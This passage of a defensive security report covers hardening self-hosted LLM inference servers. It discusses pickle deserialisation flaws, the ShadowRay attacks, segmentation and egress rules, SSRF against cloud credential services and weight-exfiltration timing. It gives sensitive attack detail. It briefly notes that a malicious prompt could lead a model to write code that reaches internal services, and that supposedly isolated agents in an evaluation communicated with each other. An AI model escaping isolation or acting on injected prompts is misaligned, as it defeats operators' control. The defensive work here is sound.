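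Ray has offered token authentication since version 2.52.0, but *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default mode. When an operator turns it on, the dashboard and other control services reject requests without the right token. If the configured token file is missing or empty, Ray stops instead of starting without protection. The whole cluster shares one fixed token, so Ray cannot give a junior developer less access than an administrator. Ray's developers describe the token as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

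Triton's controls are more precise because an operator can require a secret for one group of functions, such as loading models, without requiring one for ordinary requests. Loading models while the server runs is off by default. This default is safer because some Triton models contain code, so anyone allowed to add a model may be able to run a program. The metrics service is on by default, and NVIDIA recommends turning it off where nobody needs it.

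OpenVINO's key has much the same limitation as vLLM's. It covers text generation under /v3 but not the server's other interfaces. An operator who sets a key in either program and tests only the main path could easily conclude that the whole server is protected.

### How an open port becomes code execution

The internal channels mostly carry messages between parts of the same program. The danger of leaving one open depends on how the receiving program reads those messages. To send a Python object to another process, a program has to turn it into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes, a step called deserialisation.

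Pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes, can rebuild complicated objects because the bytes can include instructions to call functions. The receiver follows those instructions while it reads the message, so whoever writes the bytes can choose what runs. Checking the finished object is too late because the code has already run. A format like JSON avoids this because it only describes data, such as text, numbers and lists.

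If an internal port accepts connections from anyone and unpickles the data it receives, an attacker can run code with the server's privileges. On one of the example's GPU servers, that would probably give the attacker access to the storage credential, the weights and every prompt.

vLLM had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-30165. It affected an older engine, called V0, when a model ran across several machines. The secondary machines connected to the primary one through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpickled what it sent. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' explanation that an attacker would first have to take over the primary machine or redirect the traffic on the local network. The flaw was therefore mainly a way to spread from one server to the rest. A firewall that allowed connections between the servers would not have stopped an intruder who already controlled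 the primary.

Another 2025 flaw in vLLM let outsiders read data instead of running code. The primary machine published internal messages on a ZeroMQ socket bound to all interfaces. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, anyone who could reach the socket could listen to requests as they passed between machines, including customers' prompts. Red Hat and the US government's vulnerability database both score the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but Red Hat rates it as a threat to confidentiality, while the database rates it as a threat to availability. Red Hat's rating makes more sense because the socket broadcast private data and a Red Hat engineer reported the flaw.

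*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a series of pickle flaws similar to the one in vLLM. They were found by Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks that exploit such flaws. The researchers began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Llama Stack used a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The researchers then found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

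Some of the projects had copied the code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server includes code adapted from both. The evidence of copying is strong for those three but weaker for Meta and NVIDIA, whose developers could easily have chosen the same convenient function on their own. Either way, a fix in one project doesn't automatically reach the others.

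Meta fixed the flaw by switching to JSON, and Modular by switching to msgpack, another data format. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a shared secret key, which lets the receiver reject messages from anyone without the key. But if the program still unpickles the messages it accepts, a leaked key would make it vulnerable again. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, was still vulnerable in November 2025, and Lumelsky considered SGLang's fixes incomplete.

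Accounts of the vLLM flaw differ. Lumelsky lists it as critical and fixed by the move to a safer engine. The maintainers wrote that they had decided not to fix it, because the old engine, V0, had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a fix would have been "fairly invasive". OSV rates the flaw 8.0, which is high but not critical, and lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version. A company that had chosen to keep V0 for a multi-machine deployment had to upgrade or rely on its network for protection.

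Lumelsky also reports thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet. That figure is weak evidence of how many inference servers were at risk, because the researchers searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ program sends, and many unrelated programs use the library without pickle. They did, however, demonstrate working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server.

SGLang has had the same problem since. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more places where SGLang unpickled data from unauthenticated senders. Orca Security, which found them, explains that an attacker could use them only if the operator had exposed to the network the features for generating images and other media or for splitting the work on a prompt between machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. CERT/CC later described another case, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup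 feature for models spread over several machines. The feature opened a ZeroMQ socket that other machines could reach and unpickled what it received.

SGLang's web interface binds to 127.0.0.1 by default, which looks like one of the safer defaults in the comparison, but this setting does not protect a socket that another part of the program opens on a different address.

Pickled data can also come from vLLM's cache directories, which hold compiled code and other reusable files. vLLM loads these files without checking whether they have been changed, and some of the formats can run code. If the example's two servers shared a cache directory to start faster, an intruder who could write to it from one server might be able to take over the other, even with every internal port closed.

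### Network protection or secure defaults

The maintainers have a serious case for leaving security to the network. PyTorch's developers put speed first because GPU workers exchange data constantly while they produce an answer. A gateway can also handle logins, encryption and usage limits in one place for every service behind it. NVIDIA's developers designed Triton to work this way, and a company with ten different inference servers would probably rather maintain one set of access rules than ten.

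Ray's developers also argue that their software runs whatever code it receives and cannot distinguish a scientific experiment from an attack. A login would keep strangers out, but a permitted user could still do anything on the cluster. Groups that don't trust each other need separate clusters because Ray cannot isolate them within one.

The same approach continues in new software. Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for serving models across many machines, uses ZeroMQ for some coordination messages without adding authentication or encryption, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines*. NVIDIA states there that it expects these channels to stay inside a trusted network.

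This argument is weak because many operators don't have such a network, or wrongly think they do. Strangers can already reach thousands of Ollama servers, and some official instructions make exposure more likely. A private network may also contain an intruder who got in through a stolen password or an infected laptop. If every internal service trusts every machine, an intruder who controls one machine may be able to take over all the GPU servers.

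Speed is also a poor reason to leave the control endpoints open. vLLM can already check a key on /v1/chat/completions, its busiest path. Checking the same key on /pause, which an operator might use a few times a month, would add almost no delay. The maintainers' argument is much stronger for traffic between GPUs than for ordinary web requests.

Other projects have shown that safer defaults are practical. Roboflow's *Securing a Self-Hosted Server* describes an inference server whose command-line tool publishes it only on 127.0.0.1 by default, with some exceptions, although the server doesn't require a key. Docker 28 began blocking connections from other machines to container ports that the operator had never published, which some network settings had previously allowed. It did not change the default for published ports, so Docker still opens the port in Ollama's official command to any machine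 that can reach the host.

A default of 127.0.0.1 mainly protects people who are trying out a model on one machine. The example company has to change it because its gateway runs on a different machine from vLLM. A more useful default for such a company would be a key that covers every path except the health checks, with a separate key for the control endpoints. SGLang has settings for an ordinary key and an administrator's key, but leaves both unset by default.

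## Restricting who can connect to the endpoint

Many of the ports that serving software opens have no login, so access to them depends on network rules. Ray, a framework that vLLM can use to manage workers on several machines, has such a port, and attackers have twice run large campaigns against operators who left it open to the internet.

### The ShadowRay attacks

In late 2023, researchers at Bishop Fox and Protect AI, along with Sierra Haex, reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that develops it. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned Ray's Jobs service, which shares port 8265 with the web dashboard and runs any program a caller submits. The service had no login, and Anyscale didn't add one because it considered this the intended behaviour.

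Attackers may have been using the port before anyone reported the problem. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, published in March 2024, traces the earliest sign of an attack to 5 September 2023. The attackers looked for Ray dashboards on the public internet and submitted jobs that mined cryptocurrency or gave them a command line on the machine. Many of the clusters ran with root privileges, which gave the intruders full control of those machines.

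Oligo's report refers to both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Both figures can be right because a cluster contains many machines, and the cluster figure is closer to the number of victims. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. It seems to rely on Oligo's research and gives no count of its own.

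What the attackers took is less certain. The job history on some machines shows that they read the file of password hashes (scrambled copies of the users' passwords), so the theft of the hashes is well supported. Oligo also found database passwords, private login keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on the compromised machines. The attackers could have copied all of these, but Oligo doesn't show that they did.

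Oligo estimates that the machines involved might have been worth almost a billion dollars. The highest price it gives for renting one GPU machine is $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. Rental prices don't measure what the victims lost or the attackers earned. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, which doesn't suggest an income close to a billion dollars.

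### ShadowRay 2.0

A different group was using the same port in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attack spread. After reaching one machine, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. A firewall between those machines would not have helped much, because they have to communicate for Ray to work. The infected clusters then searched the internet for other open dashboards, so the attack could spread without further work by the attackers.

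One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. At another victim, the attackers could reach a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole the password to a production database. As in 2024, it is unclear whether they copied any models.

The owners could easily have missed this activity, because the attackers limited their programs to about 60% of the processors, and Ray's dashboard showed a GPU as idle while a hidden program was using 23.9 GB of its memory. The attackers also added firewall rules to keep rival attackers out. The owners should have used similar rules to restrict access from the start.

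Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another. The figures come from Shodan and include some honeypots. The growth is also uncertain, because they compare the new total with "the few thousand" of 2024 but also call it a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 servers in 2024. They give no total for compromised clusters, so it is unclear whether the second campaign reached more victims than the first.

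Removing the attackers' accounts achieved little. GitLab, a code-hosting company, closed the account that distributed their software on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Blocking internet access to port 8265 would have closed the attackers' way in wherever they hosted their files, although victims would still have had to remove any intruder already inside.

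Both reports promote Oligo's detection software, but Oligo first recommends measures that don't require it: firewall rules, a private address for Ray, and a proxy with a login in front of the dashboard.

### Was the missing login a flaw?

Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run users' code on a controlled network. It agreed that a login was desirable but postponed adding one, saying the change would be complicated and might break existing installations.

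But calling the behaviour a feature made the flaw harder to detect and fix. Although its entry in the public catalogue had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, it was tagged "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. There was also no fixed version to install, so a company that updated Ray promptly was still vulnerable if the port was open. Oligo found that people in the industry often didn't know the Jobs service existed. It also found that many ready-made installation files, and Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, set the dashboard to listen on all network interfaces.

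This last point makes Anyscale's position hard to accept, since it matters little to the victims whether the fault was in the code or the instructions.

Anyscale announced Ray's token login three days after the ShadowRay 2.0 report. KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes, can create a token for each cluster automatically (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). Token login is disabled by default in Ray's documentation, and Saglam tells operators to turn it on with a setting. The same post also describes the feature as "opt-out" at first, which would normally mean that it starts switched on.

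In both campaigns, the token would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs if the operator had turned it on and kept it secret. Separate clusters, which Ray's security guide recommends, would also have limited how far an intruder could spread through Ray's scheduler.

### Official advice and the evidence for segmentation

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and restricting the connections between them. The 2024 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends it, with protected boundaries between an AI system and the rest of an organisation's network, and firewalls that allow only listed connections. Administrators should have accounts separate from those of ordinary users and log in with multi-factor authentication from specially secured computers.

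The guidance also recommends having a way to disconnect all inbound connections during a serious incident. In the example, an administrator could delete the rule that lets the internet reach port 443. Some firewalls keep existing connections open after such a change, so the administrator might also have to stop the gateway. This procedure is worth practising before an emergency.

The 2024 text gives principles and leaves the operator to choose ports and rules. According to an NSA press release (2024), it is intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies. A small company usually has less to lose, so it may reasonably skip the special computers, but it can still follow the firewall advice cheaply.

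Most of the same agencies published further guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) supplements the 2024 text and covers AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. It recommends separating high-risk agents from other systems and preventing agents from changing logs. In one of its invented examples, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because nothing separates them from the tool.

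The latest official advice is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency dated 30 November. It reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA says these tools use familiar techniques but work faster and against more targets. The alert is more urgent than earlier advice but recommends much the same measures, telling organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, segment their networks and give public-facing machines access only to the internal systems they need.

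Neither NSA nor CISA gives a measured effect for segmentation, and no public study appears to isolate one. Simply comparing companies with and without segmented networks would be misleading. Suppose 2% of companies with segmented networks had a serious breach in a year, compared with 4% of other companies. Segmentation might have halved the risk, but the first group probably also installs updates sooner and has more security staff. It might also detect more of its breaches, which would make segmentation look less effective than it is. Insurers are perhaps best placed to separate these effects, since they can compare what customers report about their networks with later claims.

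The Ray attacks are reason enough to block access from the internet. The attackers entered through a port that strangers could reach, and a working firewall rule would have stopped them there. Dividing the internal network has a less certain benefit. It removes some routes between machines, but nobody has shown how often intruders would have used those routes or how much damage they would have done.

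### Six steps for the example deployment

The company in the example can set up its inbound rules without buying anything. Suppose its private network uses addresses that begin with 10, which internet routers do not carry traffic to. The gateway has a public address and the private address 10.0.1.10, and the GPU servers are at 10.0.2.11 and 10.0.2.12. Administrators connect through a VPN, an encrypted link that places a remote laptop on the private network, and each laptop gets one of the 16 addresses in 10.0.3.0/28.

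1. Give the GPU servers private addresses only. Check IPv6 as well as IPv4, because a server can have a private address under the older system and a public one under the newer. Private addresses do not stop connections from the company's other machines.
2. Add a default-deny rule for inbound connections. Set up the administrators' access first, or this rule will lock them out. Most firewalls automatically let through the replies to connections that they have allowed.
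3. Allow the gateway to connect to port 8000 on both GPU servers. No other machine needs that port.
4. Configure the gateway to forward only named URL paths and reject everything else.
5. Give administrators their own route through the VPN, with remote login on port 22. An administrator who needs a control endpoint such as /pause can call it while logged in to the server, so the gateway never has to forward it.
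6. Keep traffic between workers on a separate network. In the example, all of a server's workers are on the same machine, so the two servers should not be able to connect to each other at all. If the company later spread one model over both, each server would need a second network interface connected only to the other.

The resulting rules are short:

| From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
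| Any address | Gateway | TCP 443 | Allow |
| Any address | VPN server | UDP 51820 | Allow |
| Gateway (10.0.1.10) | Both GPU servers | TCP 8000 | Allow |
| VPN users (10.0.3.0/28) | Gateway, VPN server and GPU servers | TCP 22 | Allow |
| Either GPU server | The other GPU server | Any | Block |
| Any address | Any machine | Any other | Block |

UDP 51820 is the usual port for WireGuard, a common VPN program. The last row would already block traffic between the GPU servers, but a separate row makes it less likely that someone will allow it by accident. The table covers only new inbound connections, so the servers' outbound connections need rules of their own.

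These rules also block other machines from reaching PyTorch's coordination port, even though PyTorch still listens on every interface. The main advantage of a default-deny rule is that the company doesn't have to find a setting for each internal service.

The gateway needs a second list because prompts and requests to replace the model's weights both arrive on port 8000, so a firewall that filters by address and port can't distinguish them.

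| Request | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| POST to /v1/chat/completions or /v1/completions | Checks the customer's token and forwards the request |
| GET to /v1/models | Checks the customer's token and forwards the request |
| GET to /metrics, from the company's monitoring machine | Forwards the request |
| Anything else | Returns "not found" |

The third row requires the monitoring machine to go through the gateway, which lets it read only vLLM's performance statistics. A common mistake is to add a firewall rule that lets the machine connect directly to port 8000, where vLLM publishes those statistics. That rule would also let it pause the server or use any other path that doesn't require a key.

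The gateway should match the whole path rather than just its beginning. A rule that allows everything under /v1 would also allow the paths that load adapters if someone turned that feature on. A list of forbidden paths is worse, because a new version of vLLM could add a path that isn't on it.

The gateway and vLLM can also interpret the same address differently. If a path contains doubled slashes or encoded characters, the gateway might approve one reading while vLLM acts on another. To avoid this, the gateway can discard the path it received and send vLLM the approved path from its own list. It still has to check the contents of the request, since a request to a permitted path can include a harmful image address or ask for thousands of answers.

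### What each network tool can distinguish

The company could enforce these rules with several tools. A cloud security group is a firewall that the cloud provider applies outside the machine. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, has its own rules, called NetworkPolicies. A private cloud endpoint gives one service a private address inside another customer's network.

| Tool | Can distinguish | Cannot distinguish |
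|---|---|---|
| Cloud security group | Machines, by address or group, and ports | URL paths, users, or programs that share a machine's address |
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Groups of containers, by label or namespace, as well as address ranges and ports | URL paths or users |
| Private cloud endpoint | Approved cloud accounts or networks | People and programs inside an approved network |
| VPN | People or devices, by their credentials | A legitimate user and an intruder on that user's laptop |

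Security groups suit the example best. An intruder who gains root access to a GPU server can switch off that server's own firewall, but not a security group, unless the server also holds a credential for changing the cloud account. A rule can identify the gateway by its security group instead of its address, so the rule still works when the company replaces the gateway. On Amazon's cloud, the default group lets all its members connect to each other on any port, so leaving both GPU servers in it would not separate them.

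Kubernetes needs more care because, by default, any pod (a container or small group of containers that run together) can connect to any other. Once a policy for inbound traffic applies to a pod, the pod accepts only connections that a policy allows and connections from the machine it runs on. Policies identify pods mainly by labels, which don't prove identity. Anyone who can create a pod with the gateway's label in the right namespace (a named division of the cluster) gets the gateway's network access.

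Red Hat applies such a policy automatically to every Ray cluster in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its commercial platform. The policy blocks other pods from connecting to the cluster, and users reach the dashboard through a gateway that checks their login. This would address the problem behind ShadowRay without relying on each user to read Ray's security advice. Red Hat has an interest in promoting the feature and publishes no figures on how well it works, but it has begun contributing the changes to the open-source KubeRay project.

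If the company sold its model only to businesses on the same cloud, it could use a private endpoint and remove the rule that opens port 443 to the whole internet. Depending on the service, all customers' connections may reach the gateway from the same few internal addresses, so the gateway would still need tokens or certificates to tell customers apart.

A VPN is better for administrators than for customers. It identifies who is connecting, but many VPNs then give the user access to the whole private network. The example avoids this by allowing VPN users to connect only to port 22.

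### When correct rules do nothing

Kubernetes accepts and stores a NetworkPolicy even if nothing enforces it. A network plug-in has to enforce the policy, and some plug-ins, such as Flannel on its own, only connect pods and ignore policies. The operator sees no error, and the policy appears in the list as usual. The problem only shows when a pod that should have no access connects.

Containers on the host's network cause a similar problem. Operators sometimes choose this setting for GPU work because it avoids a layer of networking or makes it easier to run a model across several machines. The container then shares the host's address, and most plug-ins do not apply pod policies to it. Operators can identify these pods by checking whether a pod's address matches its host's. A security group or the host's own firewall needs to protect their ports.

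Docker can bypass a host firewall even when the container has a network of its own. When a packet arrives for a published port, Docker's rules change its destination to the container's address. Linux then treats the packet as traffic to forward, but ufw, a popular firewall tool, normally filters traffic addressed to the host itself. As a result, ufw can report that port 8081 is blocked while outside clients can still connect to it.

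The simplest fix is not to publish the port. If the gateway is on another machine and needs the port, the operator can publish it only on the server's private address, for instance with "-p 10.0.2.11:8000:8000". Operators can also filter forwarded traffic in Docker's DOCKER-USER chain of rules. Docker changes the destination before packets reach this chain, so a simple rule there has to name the container's port, not the published one. A security group avoids this problem because it filters packets before they reach the machine.

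Setting a Kubernetes service's type to "LoadBalancer", which takes one line of configuration, can also expose an endpoint to the internet. The setting makes the cloud provider create a load balancer, which receives connections and distributes them among servers. Several providers give it a public address unless the operator requests an internal one. Strangers can then reach a GPU server that has no public address of its own, because the load balancer connects to it from inside the network. Operators may notice an unexpected external address in the list of services or an extra load balancer on the cloud bill.

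High-speed links between GPU servers are harder to check. They often use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without passing the data through the operating system's kernel. Host firewalls filter traffic in the kernel, so they may have no effect on these transfers. One sign of this is that the card's counters show many gigabytes while the firewall's counters barely increase.

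A program has to register the part of a server's memory it wants to share over RDMA, so RDMA doesn't automatically open all of that memory to neighbouring servers. But the switch or cloud network still has to separate the servers, for example with a virtual network that contains only those running one model together. The example company has no such group of servers, so it can leave RDMA off.

### Testing from outside and inside

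These failures often produce no error message, so the company has to try connections that should fail. It needs one test machine outside its network and another inside, and it should know the correct result of each test in advance.

| Test from | Connection | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Every TCP port on each public address | Only 443 on the gateway answers |
| The internet | /v1/models on the gateway, without a token | The gateway refuses |
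| The internet | /version on the gateway, with a valid token | "Not found" |
| A neighbouring container | Every TCP port on both GPU servers | No connection |
| The gateway | Port 8000 on both GPU servers | A connection |
| One GPU server | Every TCP port on the other | No connection |

The outside machine should be on a different provider's network, since a computer in the office may have special access. The company should take the list of public addresses from its cloud account, including load balancers and IPv6 addresses, because a scan of the gateway alone would miss any other address that someone exposed by accident. WireGuard doesn't reply to unauthenticated packets, so the VPN port will appear closed or silent even when the VPN is working.

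The third test requests /version because it is harmless. If the tester requested /pause instead and the gateway's list of paths failed, the test would stop a working server. The test also needs a valid token, because the gateway might refuse a request without one, and the tester would then learn nothing about the list.

For the inside test, the company can start a temporary container on the same network as the gateway, but without the gateway's label or address. In Kubernetes, it should run the test once from the machine that hosts the GPU server's pod and once from another, because the host may have access that other machines lack. A timeout usually means a firewall dropped the connection attempt. "Connection refused" often means the attempt reached the server but no program was listening on that port, so the firewall may not be working.

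The successful connection from the gateway is as important as the failed connections. If the GPU servers were switched off or the tester had typed the wrong address, every forbidden connection would fail and the rules would appear to work.

A company that runs Ray should also check port 8265 and can use Anyscale's open-ports checker, which Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend. The tests are worth repeating automatically every day and after each change to the network, Docker or Kubernetes, since an update may break a rule that used to work.

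## Restricting what the endpoint can connect to

The inbound rules for the example deployment don't limit the connections that the GPU servers open. On Amazon's cloud, a new security group includes a rule that allows all outbound traffic. Unless someone removes that rule, an intruder who can run code on a server could send the weights to any machine on the internet. A customer may also be able to make the server fetch an internal page without breaking in.

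An inference server needs almost none of this access. It can answer prompts without opening any outbound connections, because the gateway opens the connection and the server replies over it. Most legitimate outbound traffic occurs at start-up, when the server fetches its container image and the 600 GB of weights.

### Listing what the servers need

The company can log the servers' outbound connections for a week that includes a restart and a new deployment. It then has to find a reason for each destination, since the log could include an intruder's connections. Some destinations will be unexpected. For example, vLLM sends anonymous usage statistics by default, and it may contact Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, even when the model files are already on disk. Operators can turn off both.

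The resulting list for the example is short:

| Destination | Port | When the servers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage, through a private endpoint | TCP 443 | Start-up |
| Image registry | TCP 443 | New deployments |
| The company's log collector | TCP 6514 | Always |
| The company's DNS resolver, which looks up names | UDP and TCP 53 | Always |
| A time server | UDP 123 | Always |
| Anything else | Any | Never, so block it |

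A rule that allows connections to a cloud's storage service often allows connections to every customer's storage, including an account the intruder has rented. A policy on the private endpoint can limit the servers to the company's own storage. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers, found such policies at only 19% of organisations on Amazon's cloud.

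The company should also restrict access to the storage itself, because limits on the GPU servers would not stop a thief with a leaked storage key. Of those organisations, 47% restricted their storage.

DNS can leak data too. Looking up a made-up name under an attacker's domain sends that name to the attacker, and the name can contain part of a key. The resolver for these servers should therefore answer queries only for names on the list.

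### How an image address becomes an internal request

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits the trust that machines on a private network place in each other. With a model that accepts images, it works like this:

1. A customer sends a question about an image and supplies a web address in place of the image file. The gateway checks the token and the path, and both are in order.
2. The inference server fetches the address from inside the company's network.
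3. If the address belongs to an internal service that trusts its neighbours, that service answers as it would answer any GPU server.
4. The inference server passes the result to the model or returns an error. Even an error can reveal whether something answered at that address.

The most valuable target is usually the cloud's credential service. On Amazon's cloud, this is the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS), which programs on a machine reach at 169.254.169.254. It gives them temporary credentials for whatever the machine is allowed to do in the cloud account. In the example, the servers could get credentials to read the weights this way instead of keeping a permanent key on disk.

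### Checking the address

vLLM has an option, "--allowed-media-domains", that limits fetching to named sites, and a setting that stops it from following redirects. It also rejects any single download over 256 MB by default. The company should use all of these, but checks on addresses have a poor record.

vLLM's maintainers offered the list of allowed domains as the remedy for an SSRF flaw in October 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, the restriction had a flaw of its own, because vLLM used different libraries to interpret the same address. One library could find an allowed site in an oddly written address while the other found an internal machine. The maintainers fixed this, but Lutra Security's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* (2026) describes the same kind of disagreement between the new check and the program that made the request. Version 0.17.0 fixed that one. Corgea, a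 security vendor, describes another part of vLLM that fetched addresses without consulting the list at all.

Redirects caused a similar failure in LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Up to version 0.14.0, it checked the first address and then followed redirects without checking where they led, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass*. An attacker could therefore reach an internal address by supplying a public one that redirected to it.

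The simplest solution is to stop fetching images from web addresses. Customers can put the image data in the request, and the gateway can reject any request that contains a web address instead. If customers need to send web addresses, a separate egress proxy in a part of the network with no route to internal machines can fetch the images. The proxy should look up each hostname once, refuse private IP addresses, connect to the same IP address it checked, and repeat this for every redirect. If these checks miss a private address, the attacker still can't reach internal machines because the proxy has no route to them.

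The October 2025 advisory, OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), argues against leaving this to outside software, which cannot easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those a user caused. That is a good reason for vLLM to have its own check, but a weaker objection to a firewall in this deployment, because vLLM needs to make almost no requests of its own after start-up.

Tools that run code need the same restrictions. vLLM's optional demonstration tools include a Python interpreter that runs model-written code in a Docker container. The container has no network isolation by default, so a malicious prompt might lead the model to write code that contacts internal services. Operators also need to test whether isolation works. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

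### Hardening the credential service

The original version of Amazon's credential service answers any plain web request from the machine, the kind an SSRF flaw lets an attacker send. The newer version, IMDSv2, first requires a PUT request, which programs use to send data rather than fetch it. The service replies with a secret token that lasts up to six hours and must accompany every later request. An attacker cannot get the token through an image loader that can only fetch pages, because the loader cannot send a PUT request.

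AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes two further protections. The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries a header that proxies normally add. It also sends the reply in packets with a counter set to one. Each device that forwards a packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet at zero, so the token cannot leave the machine. AWS's own analysis found that the PUT request and the token together block the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws, which is plausible, although AWS gives no figure.

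Containers complicate the hop limit because their traffic often takes an extra hop inside the machine. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 requires the newer service but sets the hop limit to two so that containers can use it. An image loader still can't send the PUT request, but an intruder running code in the container can.

Enforcement of IMDSv2 has grown slowly. Datadog Security Labs found that 21% of Amazon's virtual machines required it in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, put the share at about half and found it lower among older machines. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS planned to change the default from mid-2024, but a new default does little for machines already running. Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protection by default, according to an earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud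 Security*.

The example company should require IMDSv2 and also block the vLLM container from reaching the credential service. A small program on the host can use the service to download the weights to disk, and vLLM can load them from there. Amazon's security groups don't filter traffic to the credential service, so the company has to use the host's firewall, or set the counter to one and give the container its own network.

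### The LMDeploy attack and the time to patch

LMDeploy's earlier SSRF flaw was simpler than the one with redirects, because versions before 0.12.3 fetched any image address without checking it. The advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), also notes that LMDeploy listened on all interfaces and had API keys off by default, so anyone who could reach the server needed no login.

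Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the original observation of an attack. Sysdig, which sells detection software, set up a decoy running the vulnerable version soon after GitHub listed the flaw in its main advisory database on 21 April 2026. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, using some to try to make the server contact Amazon's credential service, a database and other local services, one to test whether the server could reach the internet, and another to try a control endpoint that disconnects servers sharing work.

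The 12.5-hour figure depends on which notice one counts from. LMDeploy's maintainers had published the advisory on their project page on 18 April, about 84 hours before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count from that notice because such notices are hard to search. The decoy also went up after the main listing, so it could not have recorded earlier attacks, and somebody may have attacked a real server sooner.

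Sysdig reports that no public attack code existed at the time, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the official record, noted a public proof of concept nearly ten hours before the attack. Both can be right, because the advisory contained a sample request, which was almost all an attacker needed.

It is less clear how much an attacker could have gained. The advisory's test showed that the server would connect to an address the researcher chose, but did not show that it would return real credentials. The server might fail to open a list of credentials because it is not an image. The published scores for the later redirect flaw reflect similar doubt. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.2 that includes no loss of confidential data, while VulnCheck's score of 7.7 includes a serious loss of such data in connected systems.

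Even so, few companies install updates within 12.5 hours. If a company updates once a week and a flaw becomes public at a random time, the chance that the next update comes within 12.5 hours is 12.5/168, or about 7%. Measured from the earlier notice, the chance is about 50%, but only for a company that watches LMDeploy's project page.

Even immediate updates would not have protected operators from the redirect flaw. A researcher reported it on 12 June 2026 and published it on 18 July after getting no answer. The maintainers corrected the development code two days later but had not released a fixed version when OX Security wrote about the flaw. OX Security, which sells security products, advised operators to block outbound requests to private addresses and the credential service in the meantime.

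The amount of patching is growing too. Datadog found that the median cloud workload had 4 serious known flaws in February 2026 and 16 in November. Many of these probably can't be exploited in practice, but somebody still has to work out which ones can.

This favours isolation as the first defence, because an egress rule works before anyone has discovered the flaw, but the company still has to install updates. Egress rules would not have protected LMDeploy's control endpoint, and they can't protect an internal service that the server is allowed to reach.

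### How long the weights take to leave

Egress rules limit where data can go, and bandwidth limits restrict how fast it can leave. The weights are large enough for the second kind of limit to help. The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed, and 600 GB is 4.8 trillion bits:

- At 10 Gbit/s, a common speed for a server's network connection, the transfer takes 480 seconds, or 8 minutes.
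- At 1 Mbit/s, it takes 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days.
- At the servers' normal output of 20 kilobytes of text a second, it takes 30 million seconds, or about 347 days.

The gateway has to cap the size of each answer and the total rate, because the last figure is not itself a limit. An intruder who controls the inference server could skip the model and send a file through the gateway at full network speed.

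Protocol overhead can make the theft slower or faster. Packet headers typically add a few per cent to a transfer, and encoding the weights as text adds about a third, which would stretch 347 days to about 463. But the company also has to set a higher cap to allow for overhead, because servers often stream each token in its own message with labels and identifiers. If each message takes 250 bytes, normal traffic at full load is 10 Mbit/s, and a thief who could use all of that would need only 5.6 days.

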